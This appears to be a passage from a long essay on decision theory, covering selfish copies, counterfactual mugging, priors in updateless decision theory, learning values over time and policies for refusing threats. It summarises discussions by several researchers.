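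Taking account of correlated choices doesn't remove the conflict. If both copies had the choice, reasoned alike and followed functional decision theory, each would give even without caring about the other, because each would then get 2 units instead of 1. But in Wei Dai's example only one copy chooses, and she gets nothing by giving.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Wei Dai lists three designs for a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that predicts its future inputs and tries to maximize the reward they bring. Before the copying, such an agent wants tomorrow's chooser to give, because it thinks it is equally likely to become either copy. On average, giving is worth 1 unit to it and taking is worth half a unit. After the copying, the chooser knows which pleasures she will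 feel, so she takes the 1 unit.

The second design has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. If the agent is copied, the description may fit both the original and the copy, or only the original. Either way, both have the same utility function, so they agree on what the chooser should do.

In the third design, the agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. For example, four identical agents are in separate rooms, two red and two blue, and one room of each colour is cold. At first, each agent cares about all four. One of them sees red walls and stops caring about the two in the blue rooms. When it then feels the cold, it stops caring about the agent in the warm red room too, and now cares only about itself.

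Only the second design is stable. The first and third agents would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after the coin landed tails, although they would have wanted to be agents that pay. The first refuses because it will never perceive the $10,000 it would have received on heads, and the third because it has stopped caring about the agent that sees heads. Some readers doubted that AIXI could face the problem, because it has no way to locate itself in the world it is predicting. Wei Dai answered with a simplified version of AIXI that considers only two worlds, one for heads and one for tails. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the heads world a probability of zero, so paying looks like a pure loss.

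Wei Dai thinks the stable design doesn't describe humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Without one, a newborn can't prefer the welfare of a person with a particular face and history. Dai suspects that people either have one of the unstable designs, or had one earlier in life and have since changed themselves to have the stable one.

One reader objected that an agent doesn't need a description, because it can point to itself. A computer can store a file's position without storing its contents, and that position still leads to the right file if someone moves the whole computer to another building. This explains well how a child could be selfish before knowing much about herself, but it doesn't make the selfishness stable. Pointing works for people because nobody has yet copied them. If someone copies the computer and then edits the file on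 one machine, the same position leads to different contents on the two machines.

Another reader thought selfishness needed no explanation, since people feel only their own pleasures and pains and naturally care most about those. Wei Dai replied that this account describes his first design, which explains selfishness well enough but is unstable.

### Freezing, rewinding or keeping the unstable rule

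An AI built on the third design would see that its current values will do better if they stop changing, so it would turn itself into an agent of the second kind, with its values at that moment fixed permanently. Wei Dai thinks people have more options, because they can judge their way of choosing by its own standards and also ask whether it is right, even if they can't say exactly what standard they are using for that.

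A person could freeze her selfish values, as the AI would, but the effect depends on when she does it. If Nora freezes her values tonight, both copies will care about both copies, and the chooser will give up 1 unit so that the other can have 2. If each copy freezes her own values tomorrow, the chooser will never again be willing to make that trade. Similarly, an agent that freezes its values after seeing tails will refuse to pay this time, but it will pay in later cases where the coin hasn't landed yet. Freezing therefore has the same limitation as the successor a CDT agent would build, which takes one box only from predictors who haven't examined it yet.

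The woman in Bomb could adopt UDT when she sees the bomb, with her beliefs at that moment as her prior and a utility function that counts only people who have seen it. She would then take the safe box, but she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way, because she would be permanently devoted to whoever had seen that bomb. Wei Dai thinks a person might reasonably hesitate for a long time before committing to such an alien concern.

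Someone who thinks it was a mistake to let observations change her values could return to her earlier ones. If the copies go back to what Nora wanted the night before, the chooser gives. But the same reasoning applies to every earlier observation, so there is no obvious place to stop, and an agent of the third kind that goes back to before its first observation isn't selfish at all. Nora may be glad to return to the values she had the night before without wanting those she had before she knew which baby she was.

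One reader suggested that people may not really be selfish, and may only act as if other people's experiences were less real than their own. If so, an egoist who gave up her selfishness would be correcting a false belief and losing nothing she valued, which would make a complete rewinding easier to accept. The reader doubted that neuroscience could settle whether people are selfish or only act this way, because choosing between these two descriptions of the same brain is partly a moral judgement.

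The last option is to keep the unstable rule. Wei Dai tentatively defends it by suggesting that people may value having a way of choosing that isn't too alien. Anthony DiGiovanni offers a stronger defence, based on Brian Hedden's view that rationality applies to a person at a single time. On that view, Nora tonight and the chooser tomorrow are as separate as two different people, so wanting different things doesn't make either of them irrational. Gustafsson replies to Hedden that a pumped agent wants the same thing at every step, but this doesn't apply to Nora and the chooser, who want different things. Nora still pays the technician, though, and has to regard his fee as the ordinary cost of dealing with someone whose interests differ from hers.

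Wei Dai didn't choose among the three. He concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

### Values that UDT has no place for

LessWrong presents UDT as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, but it works only if the agent's utility function stays the same. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai says that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values by implicitly assuming that the agent doesn't have any. The assumption comes from the utility function, which assigns a number to a complete history of the world. Such a history lists everything that happens to everyone without marking anyone as "me". People do seem to have indexical values, and Dai lists what to do about them among several problems that UDT has left open.

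He had explained much earlier why utilities might have to belong to whole histories. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) describes a game in which a person is copied while asleep. The original and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A if the original presses it and vaccine B if the clone does. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Because the copies and their rooms are identical, both copies will press the same button. If they both press A, there is a 50% chance that neither will be immune, whereas if they both press C, exactly one of them will be.

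Someone who wants to ensure that at least one copy is immune will press C. But she can't reach this choice by assigning a utility to "I receive vaccine A", because whether that is good depends on which vaccine the other copy receives. She has to evaluate both copies' outcomes together, and then it makes no difference which copy she is. A copy who cares only about herself has a 50% chance of immunity whichever button she presses, so she has no reason to prefer C.

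A UDT agent can still care more about some of its copies than others. Wei Dai has pointed out that its utility function can give them different weights, as long as the weights never change in response to what the agent observes. Suppose Nora's utility function counts the pleasure of whoever wakes in room 1 three times as heavily as that of whoever wakes in room 2. If the chooser is in room 1, taking is worth 1 × 3 = 3 and giving is worth 2, so she takes. If the chooser is in room 2, taking is worth 1 and giving is worth 2 × 3 = 6, so she gives.

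| Whose pleasure counts | Chooser in room 1 | Chooser in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies equally | Gives 2 | Gives 2 |
| The woman in room 1, three times as much | Takes 1 | Gives 2 |
| "Me", three times as much | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |

The plans in the first two rows of the table are stable, in that Nora accepts them in advance and both copies agree with them afterwards. The third row looks like ordinary selfishness, and it is the only one in which each copy favours herself. No fixed set of weights can produce it, because the heavier weight would have to move from one room to the other depending on which copy was choosing.

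### Bargaining between copies

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied to the 2023 essay that the conflict is a failure of rationality that agents should be able to repair. She argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. She compared selfish copies, which exist in different places, to the successive selves of a hyperbolic discounter, which exist at different times and also disagree about what is valuable. In her view, humans may really have both kinds of disagreement, but a rational agent should settle them by internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

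Negotiation works only if the copies bargain before finding out which of them has the choice. In the bargaining process that Kosoy describes in the same exchange, each party first holds out for its best outcome and then lowers its demands until some group can guarantee what its members are asking for. Each party ends up with at least what it could have secured alone. The chooser can secure 1 unit alone, and the other copy has nothing to offer her, so bargaining after they wake won't persuade her to give. If they could bargain before finding out who had the choice, both would agree that the chooser should give, since each would then expect 1 unit on average instead of half a unit. But the copies would have nothing to disagree about at that point, so Nora could settle the matter by herself.

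Kosoy's own theory of agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, allows an agent to care only about its own observations, but the copies of such an agent all value each other equally. She doesn't think this disqualifies the theory as a model of human values. She is more worried about what she calls the monotonicity problem. One response, which she dislikes, is to accept that only the best-off copy matters and that experiences worse than death don't count. The alternatives are to find different mathematics or to admit that humans are not agents of this kind. Wei Dai said he couldn't judge the details, but still considered most of the problems far from solved.

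### Whether decision theory is to blame

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the disagreement is mostly about preferences. He imagines a creature that pursues its goals sensibly every day but gets new ones every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty, and it would like to stop its goals from changing. On Tuesday it wants to create joy. It isn't irrational to do so, and it has no special duty to finish Monday's project.

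Christiano thinks that people are like this creature without noticing it. Suppose that at seven he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at eight. If he has to stub his toe in one of the two cases, he doesn't mind which. A minute after the bell rings, he would much rather have stubbed it in the case where the bell stayed silent. The natural explanation is that he has only learned which case is real and his preferences haven't changed, so he changes the example to make both cases real. At seven a machine copies him and sends one copy to a city where the bell will ring and the other to a city where it won't. He knew beforehand that he cared about both copies, but the one who hears the bell would now rather the other one stubbed his toe.

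One could still argue that he cared about a single person all along and just didn't know which copy he would be. Christiano doubts there is any such fact to know. He adds that it makes little difference whether we say his preferences changed or that they always referred to "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changed.

On this account, UDT gives good advice to someone who goes on caring about every copy and bad advice to someone who doesn't. It doesn't correct an error in the reasoning of Nora's copies. Whether a person cares about every copy can also depend on what is at stake. Christiano's interests conflict with those of his counterpart in the other city only over the stubbed toe. He would pay $1 to give his counterpart $2 if both of them meant to spend the money on improving the world, since it doesn't matter to him who does the good.

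Responding to a similar suggestion, Wei Dai agrees that a difference in values explains much of why people find UDT counterintuitive, but he denies that the dispute is mainly about words. A person with indexical values who follows CDT would abandon both the values and the theory as soon as she could rewrite her own mind, so it isn't enough for her to say that these are her values.

Christiano partly agrees. He would resolve, if he could, to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he was, though he has no particular wish to undo changes that have already happened. He argues that someone whose preferences are about to turn at random into one of two sets should give something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture of both. This is a good argument for Nora tonight, but a much weaker one for tomorrow's chooser, who gives up 1 unit under the mixture and receives nothing. She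 would gain only if machines copied her often and she was on the receiving end often enough.

### Two people who both call themselves selfish

Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a clear enough concept for an agent to preserve or lose it. He uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about what someone should think when they don't know which of several identical people they are. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one woman, who is equally likely to be Beauty or Snow White. If it lands tails, the machine creates both, in separate rooms. The women are identical apart from their names, which they don't know. The machine offers each woman a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it. Since the women are identical, they will make the same decision.

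Suppose Beauty is selfish. If the coin lands tails, she cares about her own money and not about Snow White's. If it lands heads, the machine creates only Snow White, and whether Beauty cares about that world depends on what she identifies with. If she identifies with a particular body, that world doesn't matter to her, because she isn't in it. If she identifies with a particular mind, it matters as much as the world in which the machine creates her, because the one woman in it has exactly her mind. The table gives Beauty's utility if everyone pays £x for the coupon.

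| Beauty's kind of selfishness | Heads, only Beauty exists (25%) | Heads, only Snow White exists (25%) | Tails, both exist (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −x | 0 | 1 − x |
| Psychological | −x | −x | 1 − x |

Buying at a price of £x has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.75x for the physically selfish Beauty, so she will pay up to about 67p. For the psychologically selfish Beauty it is 0.5 − x, so she will pay at most 50p. At 60p, the first buys and the second refuses, although they have the same beliefs about the coin and each would say she cares only about herself.

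In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness coincide, because every person has one body and one continuous stream of memories. Armstrong points out that people faced no evolutionary pressure to develop reliable intuitions about duplication and amnesia. He thinks philosophers usually reason in the wrong direction when they try to establish which future person will be me and then conclude that I should care about that person. They could instead start with whom an agent cares about and use that to define a useful notion of identity for that agent. If he is right, there is no correct answer about identity for Nora's copies to get wrong when they stop caring about each other.

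Armstrong can find a policy for his selfish women because they don't yet know their names, and any price that suits one also suits the other. But he needs an extra principle to link their choices, and he admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it. He suggests treating the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow. His principle that an agent can commit itself to a future choice excludes selfish copies, because their preferences differ. He says it isn't obvious that the Monday version of a woman with amnesia would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday version could have three. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

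### Which kinds of self-concern survive

Derek Parfit's argument about personal identity suggests that Nora loses little by caring about both copies. As Moore and Gottlieb summarise it in *Never forget where you came from*, personal identity can't justify special concern for one's own future. In some of Parfit's cases, a future person is a copy of me and not me, yet I have just as much reason to care about her as if she were me. In others, there is no real answer to whether a future person will be me. If Parfit is right, Nora's equal concern for the two women who will wake tomorrow is as reasonable as ordinary concern for her own old age.

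Parfit's argument helps less with the chooser. Tonight, Nora's memories and plans are about to continue in both women, but tomorrow neither woman's later life will continue the other's. If this kind of continuity justifies special concern, the chooser has more reason to care about her own future than about the other copy's. Parfit's view therefore supports equal concern before the copying and allows unequal concern afterwards, and that change lets the technician charge his fee.

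Under UDT, an agent can still care about itself in particular, but only as someone it can describe in advance. Nora can care especially about the woman born in a certain town on a certain day. If only the original counts as having been born there, both copies will serve the original. She can also care about everyone who will remember being her tonight, which is probably closer to what most people would want, but then she has to decide in advance how to count them. If she counts two happy copies as twice as good as one, she will pay up to 67p for Armstrong's coupon. If only their average happiness matters, she will pay up to 50p.

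An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) can still be selfish in many ordinary ways. A patient competing with a stranger for a single dose of medicine can follow UDT and want the dose for herself, because each patient's utility function can refer to that patient in particular. But this reference has to be in the utility function from the start, as it can be if she adopts UDT as an adult, with the values and knowledge she has then. If she instead judges policies from a point before she knew anything, including who she was, she also sets aside all the values she acquired later, and she will count herself as only one of the many people she might have turned out to be.

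An agent that chooses policies can't keep a preference for whoever turns out to be "me". When the chooser wakes up in room 2 with a headache, she wants the pleasure for herself because she feels her own pain and not the other woman's. A UDT agent can have the same headache and the same wish for relief. But if she and Nora value both copies equally, she gives her own wish no more weight than the other woman's, and she gives the 2 units away.

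## Whether a policy chosen in advance serves what the agent cares about now

When one of Nora's copies gives up her own pleasure, a woman in another room enjoys twice as much, but an agent that pays $100 in counterfactual mugging seems to benefit nobody. It would have received the $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, and the coin landed tails. An agent that never gives in to blackmail is in a similar position if a blackmailer misjudges it and carries out his threat. It suffers the damage for the sake of cases in which he would have judged it correctly and left it alone.

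The sacrifice is hardest to explain when the agent never adopted the policy in advance. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post written after Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT in June 2026, describes an AI that is blackmailed as soon as it is created, before it has had time to make commitments or rewrite itself. The post argues that the AI's refusal to pay makes sense only on some unusual view of what exists, and that defenders of FDT should say which view they hold.

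### What the sacrifice could be for

The other cases may be real. If there is a branch where the coin landed heads, the agent's policy earns $10,000 there, and paying $100 is like sending money to a relative abroad. Wei Dai had something like this in mind when he proposed UDT. In the discussion of the post, he recalls that his original agent was a program that cared about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He suggested assuming by default that all such structures might exist, an idea he took from the physicist Max Tegmark, and he agrees that presentations of FDT have played this down. But the existence of other branches isn't enough to justify paying. Nora's chooser knows that the other copy exists and still wants the pleasure for herself.

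A second view is that the agent's choice affects which reality is the actual one. Soares reasons in roughly this way about the dying hitchhiker. Suppose the driver always predicts correctly whether a hitchhiker will pay, and a hitchhiker who has reached the city considers walking away without paying. The driver would have left such a person behind, so Soares thinks the hitchhiker should imagine that walking away leads to dying in the desert, despite remembering the drive. On this view, a hitchhiker who pays isn't turning down a free $1,000, because being in the city and not paying was never possible. Soares accepts that a critic could fairly call this wrong about how the world works.

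This view can't justify paying in counterfactual mugging. The coin would have landed tails whatever the agent's policy was, so refusing to pay is consistent with everything the agent sees.

On a third view, the agent is an abstract computation, which may run in a predictor's model as well as in the agent's head. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have run the same computation to find out whether the agent would pay on tails. The agent therefore can't tell whether its answer will cost $100 or earn $10,000. This resembles an agent's suspicion that it is a simulation, but the post points out that FDT is also supposed to apply to predictors who are right only 60% of the time and simulate nobody in detail. An agent that can see the predictor holding out his hand has excellent evidence that it isn't a rough model in his head. To reach FDT's answer this way, it would have to ignore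 that evidence, and so doubt whether its own experience is happening at all.

Finally, the agent might simply value what happens in branches it knows to be unreal. Wei Dai's first proposal also allowed for this, since he said people might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist. The post dismisses this as a formal trick, on the grounds that nobody cares about something they don't feel is real in some way. A near-counterexample is a woman who is ashamed to realise that she would have betrayed a friend under pressure she never faced. But she is ashamed of her actual character, which is very different from valuing $10,000 that nobody receives.

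If this is the right justification, adopting UDT can involve changing one's values. The insurer's customer would have to start giving weight to a fire that never happened, and that would be as much a new concern as the pride in Schwarz's proposal.

Paul Christiano avoids choosing between these views. The post quotes him as saying he isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether he doesn't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about him. Someone who takes the second possibility seriously can pay the $100 without deciding what is real.

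Several readers denied that the question requires any metaphysics. One compared refusing blackmail to playing a single game of poker against a stranger. The best strategy may be to fold a certain hand some of the time, so the player rolls a die to decide whether to fold, without wondering whether he is helping other versions of himself. However, in a game-theoretic equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves with the same expected value, so folding doesn't lower his expected winnings, whereas the agent that pays on tails loses $100.

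Demski's essay *coherent care* makes room for both attitudes. He treats an agent as many decisions that serve a shared purpose, and holds that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. If the purpose is to do well on average across heads and tails, refusing to pay works against it. But an agent may instead want to do well in the real world, whichever that turns out to be. Heads and tails are then like two parties with separate interests, and a policy is acceptable unless another policy is better for one party and no worse for the other. Paying brings $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while refusing brings nothing in either case, so both policies are acceptable. Demski warns that he hasn't fully worked this out. If he is right, the theory suits agents that care about the average across heads and tails, but not agents that care about the real world alone.

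### Lizard World

An agent that cares about ruled-out cases also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Under UDT, the prior determines these weights. Demski considers it a real drawback of the theory that the agent has to get a prior from somewhere.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski imagines a predictor who asks an agent for $100 every week because of a single coin toss that landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which he predicted that it would pay on tails. A UDT agent pays every time because the calculation never changes, and after a hundred weeks it has given away $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel like fools by then, although one reader said the result seemed fine to him.

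The prior can also lead an agent to refuse the counterfactual mugger. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where the lizards admire agents that choose by their current beliefs and reward any agent whose policy is to do so. They make an exception for their own offer, since an agent that went purely by its current beliefs would ignore that offer when on Earth. To use an invented figure, suppose an agent gets $20,000 in Lizard World if its policy is to refuse the mugger on Earth.

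| Policy on Earth | Average result on Earth | Result in Lizard World | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$4,950 | $0 | +$2,475 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | +$20,000 | +$10,000 |

The agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. UDT is supposed to recommend paying in counterfactual mugging, but does so only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the mugger's offer. If the lizards paid $5 million, a prior probability of one in a thousand would be enough to make the agent refuse.

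A reader objected that ordinary reasoners have the same problem. Someone might never eat apples because she believes that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward her for it after death. Demski replies that an ordinary reasoner can at least respond to evidence. She becomes certain that she lives on Earth almost as soon as she looks around, and then ignores Lizard World when she chooses. A UDT agent sees the same evidence but still gives Lizard World half the weight when it chooses.

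Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel out Lizard World. Demski conceded he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels. He still expects an agent with a broad prior to often be influenced more by imaginary possibilities than by what it knows about its own world.

A defender of UDT can answer that the agent does worse on Earth only when it expects to do better elsewhere. This is a good reason only if the prior is good. Descriptions of counterfactual mugging stipulate that the coin is fair and the predictor honest. An agent in the world has to learn such things, which requires a prior that takes many strange possibilities seriously. Under UDT, those possibilities can keep affecting its choices after the evidence has ruled them out.

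### Losing the use of what one learns

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, argued in 2024 that no agent can fully escape this problem. If an agent lets its choices depend on a fact, it can use the fact to get what it wants, but it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have learned the opposite. To keep that cooperation, it has to ignore the fact and give up whatever it could have gained by using it.

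Yudkowsky objected that a UDT agent has no reason to avoid information, and Soto agrees. But the agent has to decide beforehand which facts may influence which choices, and it may decide badly because it knows too little. For example, someone who commits early in a stand-off to avoid giving an opponent power over her may do so before she understands who she is dealing with.

An agent that could foresee every use of a fact could easily avoid the problem by deciding in advance where to use it. If knowing the trillionth digit of pi would help only in a television quiz, the agent could resolve to use the digit there and disregard it everywhere else. But people usually learn things without knowing what they will be useful for. The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would already depend on what it had learned.

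The digit of pi can also replace the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and he predicts that the agent would have paid had it been even. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 on average. It then works out that the digit is even. An agent that pays anyway is logically updateless, meaning it sticks to the policy that was best before it learned a mathematical fact.

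It is harder to say what this agent is paying for, because an even digit of pi could not have been odd, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. Wei Dai says that ignoring evidence about a coin fits well with the belief that all possible worlds exist, but that it seems to make no sense to think impossible worlds exist too. The early versions of UDT take mathematical discoveries into account, and he finds the later attempt to change this unsatisfying. There is no consistent way to describe what would have happened if the digit had been odd, although someone could still claim to care about it.

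*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests treating the discovery as an experience that might be mistaken. The digit could be odd, and the agent could be confused about its own calculation. This replaces an impossible world with an ordinary one that contains an error. But if the agent goes by the probability of an error, it should pay only if it thinks the chance that it got the digit wrong is more than about 1%. Checking the calculation would soon remove its reason to pay. A critic added that the suggestion imagines an agent whose thinking has broken down, which is a poor guide to what a sound agent would do.

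Some mathematical facts are also harder to imagine being false than others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts a digit of pi with the fact that there are infinitely many primes. An agent could be wrong about one distant digit and otherwise think normally, but an agent that didn't accept the fact about primes would have to lack much of its ability to do advanced mathematics. The predictor would have to decide what else to change when he imagined such an agent, and the real agent would have no reason to pay unless it considered his decision fair.

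### Values the earlier self did not have

Ngo has also asked whose values the policy should serve. In UDT2, a later version of UDT, the agent returns to an earlier state of belief, briefly looks for the policy that would best serve its present utility function, and then applies that policy to its situation. Meacham's variant with initial probabilities and present utilities does much the same. Ngo finds this suspicious, and asks how an agent would know what it cares about if it has gone back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is.

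Suppose a man adopts UDT at twenty, when he cares most about travel, and has a daughter at thirty. If he follows the policy that best serves the values he had at twenty, he may have to sacrifice his daughter's interests for trips he no longer wants. He could instead choose the policy by his present values, but then he has to imagine his younger self planning for a child who meant nothing to him. His younger self would not have chosen that policy and might have given something up to prevent it, so he loses the consistency over time that was one of UDT's main attractions.

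Ngo first considered letting the earlier self choose both a policy and a way of learning values. But the earlier self would need to compare outcomes that are good by different values, and there is no standard way to do that. He concluded that the agent has to return to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs, including any preferences about how its values should develop. He says this brings UDT closer to an ethical theory. Someone replied that UDT was always meant to preserve the earlier preferences, and that its designers would regard a changed utility function as a bug.

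An earlier self that is unsure what matters may want its successor to find out, but Demski shows how this can fail. In the example, an AI has to make either puppies or rainbows. It gives each a 50% chance of being what is truly valuable, and it will later see evidence that settles the question. Putting all its effort into rainbows creates 100 units of value if rainbows are valuable. Puppies are harder to make, so the same effort creates 90 units if puppies are valuable.

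| Policy | Average if only what the AI really makes counts | Average if what it would have made on the opposite evidence also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the AI does best by following the evidence. In the second, puppies and rainbows both matter regardless of which the evidence favours. The AI then makes rainbows whatever it learns, because they are easier to make.

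Many moral convictions work like the second column. Someone who has come to think cruelty is wrong usually believes that it would still be wrong if she had grown up enjoying it. She cares about what she would have done in that other life, and this kind of concern stops the AI from learning. A participant in the discussion with Ngo complained that such an agent lets itself be exploited by possible versions of itself that care about things that are easy to achieve. Ngo accepts some bargains of this kind, but he thinks that pain being easier to produce than pleasure would be a crazy reason to give everything to a being that wants pain.

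He compares a commitment to a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns. He suggests that childhood trauma is evolution's way of implementing UDT. Someone whom society frightened into conformity as a child may keep obeying as an adult, despite having many more options. Such commitments can be useful. For example, someone who flies into a rage at a certain kind of mistreatment is harder to mistreat in that way. But people acquire these commitments too early to know about better alternatives.

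It is also unclear which earlier self should be in charge. Wei Dai raised this in the discussion under DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Suppose DiGiovanni resolves today that once he is convinced UDT is correct, he will permanently follow the prior he has now. When he is convinced, he could reason that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about UDT, and that only an accident of history prevented it. Dai sees nothing to stop him from acting as if he had made it then. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that kind of power.

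An agent should sometimes defer to its earlier self. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz discusses people whose evidence gets worse, so that they know less about their position in the world than they used to. He thinks they should keep the beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, partly because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit them. But a UDT agent defers to an earlier self who knew less than it does now.

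### Ways of letting the agent learn

Demski considers an agent that follows UDT but gradually replaces its prior with better-informed ones, so that it eventually takes every fact into account. It would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop, and it would eventually forget about the lizards. He doesn't insist that rational agents work this way. This approach brings back dynamic inconsistency. Before the toss, the agent would have wanted to pay for ever, and a predictor who foresees that it will stop after a year will pay it for only a year on heads.

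Demski also sketches a bargain between the agent on heads and the agent on tails. Suppose the agent has $500, the mugger will ask five times, and the agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying twice leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives zero, because it leaves nothing on tails. So the agent pays twice and is never ruined, but its average final wealth is $10,400 instead of the $25,250 from always paying. Demski admits that the agent on tails has no obvious motive to take part, since the agent on heads can offer it nothing in return. He imagines the payments as part of some larger deal.

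DiGiovanni would let the agent learn everything at once. He thinks it should commit to a policy when it has the chance and otherwise act on what it now believes, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". Such an agent can be exploited in a version of Sleeping Beauty with two bets. Scientists will wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they will wake her twice, and she won't remember the first waking. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer her another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

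The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, she thinks heads is one-third likely, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she follows EDT, she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings on tails and win $12 in total, so she values accepting the waking bet at about $1.67. She takes every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then by the time she wakes she is no longer choosing between whole plans, and the second bet is a good one by her own standards. He therefore accepts that an agent can be exploited whenever it has had no chance to commit in advance. The newly created AI facing a blackmailer has had no such chance, so on his view it pays.

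Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* describes an approach that keeps more of UDT. When the agent thinks of a possibility for the first time, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, and switches to the policy that is best by the revised prior. Ordinary evidence doesn't trigger such a revision. Learning that it lives on Earth therefore doesn't help an agent that had already given Lizard World a 50% chance, though a better theory of how to set priors might. The proposal leaves open whether the agent should revise its values in the same way.

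Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Alice loses 1 unit if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and 10 if they crash. She loses nothing if only he swerves. She believes that he can predict her perfectly and will swerve if he expects her to go straight, so she plans never to swerve. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

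Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy drivers a 30% chance from the start. By this revised prior, her old policy costs 3 units on average, and a policy of swerving when the other driver doesn't costs 1, so she swerves. She would stick to the old policy only if she thought that crazy drivers were less than 10% likely. But a sane driver who can predict that she will revise her prior will go straight to make her consider that he might be crazy. Against him, she loses 1 unit that a more stubborn driver would have kept.

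Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that revises its policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. This agent is safe from the sane driver but crashes into the crazy one, even though it should have swerved according to its revised prior. They prove that no version of the agent can always avoid both being exploited and acting against its revised prior, and they prefer the version that can be exploited.

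## Whether refusing threats protects what the agent cares about

The driver who goes straight at Alice has power over her only because she doesn't want to crash. Every threat likewise aims at something the target values, so anything an agent cares about gives others a possible way to control that agent.

Suppose a burglar takes a painting from a museum and tells the curator he will burn it unless she pays him $100,000. Losing the painting would be as bad for her as losing $1 million. Burning it would gain the burglar nothing, and the added risk of arrest is as bad for him as losing $5,000. He can demand more money the more the curator values the painting. If she thought it was worthless, she would not pay, and a burglar who knew this would not have taken it.

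The owner of a painting could protect herself from ransom threats by ceasing to care about it, but then she would have given up what she wanted to protect. Refusing to pay any ransom seems better because she can go on caring about the painting. This policy deters burglars who choose their victims by predicting what they will do, just as it deters a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. But if a burglar steals the painting anyway, he will burn it when she refuses to pay.

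If an agent refuses a threat and it is carried out, the harm falls on whatever she cares about that was threatened, such as a painting. Someone may be willing to risk her own money or life to avoid being a person who gives in, but risking somebody else's life is harder to justify. In Parfit's example, a robber threatens a man's children, who would suffer most of the harm if their father refused and the robber carried out his threat.

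### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) refuses a blackmailer who chose it because he expected it to pay, but pays a mugger who threatens everyone. This gives blackmailers a reason to become muggers. In a forum exchange about Yudkowsky's views on threats, a critic from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, argued that the threatener and the target can each adapt to the other's policy or ignore it. Each would like to ignore it, the target so that the threatener sees no point in threatening, and the threatener so that the target sees no point in refusing.

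| | Burglar steals only if he expects payment | Burglar steals whatever he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Curator never pays | No theft | She loses $1,000,000, he loses $5,000 |
| Curator pays only burglars who steal whatever they expect | No theft | She loses $100,000, he gains $100,000 |

If the burglar is sure that the curator will never pay, he does best to leave her alone, because stealing benefits him only where he expects payment. If she is sure that he will steal whether or not he expects payment, she does best to pay him. Each therefore wants the other to have to accept his or her policy as fixed, and the table shows no advantage for either of them.

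Soares thinks most people who consider making a threat do so because it might work, and few would carry it out if they knew for certain that it would achieve nothing. If an agent gave in to those few, others would have a reason to alter their own minds to become like them and then hide the evidence. Soares therefore expects capable agents to refuse both kinds of threatener. He presents this as a strong guess about whom such agents are likely to meet, and he is less sure about creatures that evolved to be vengeful for unrelated reasons.

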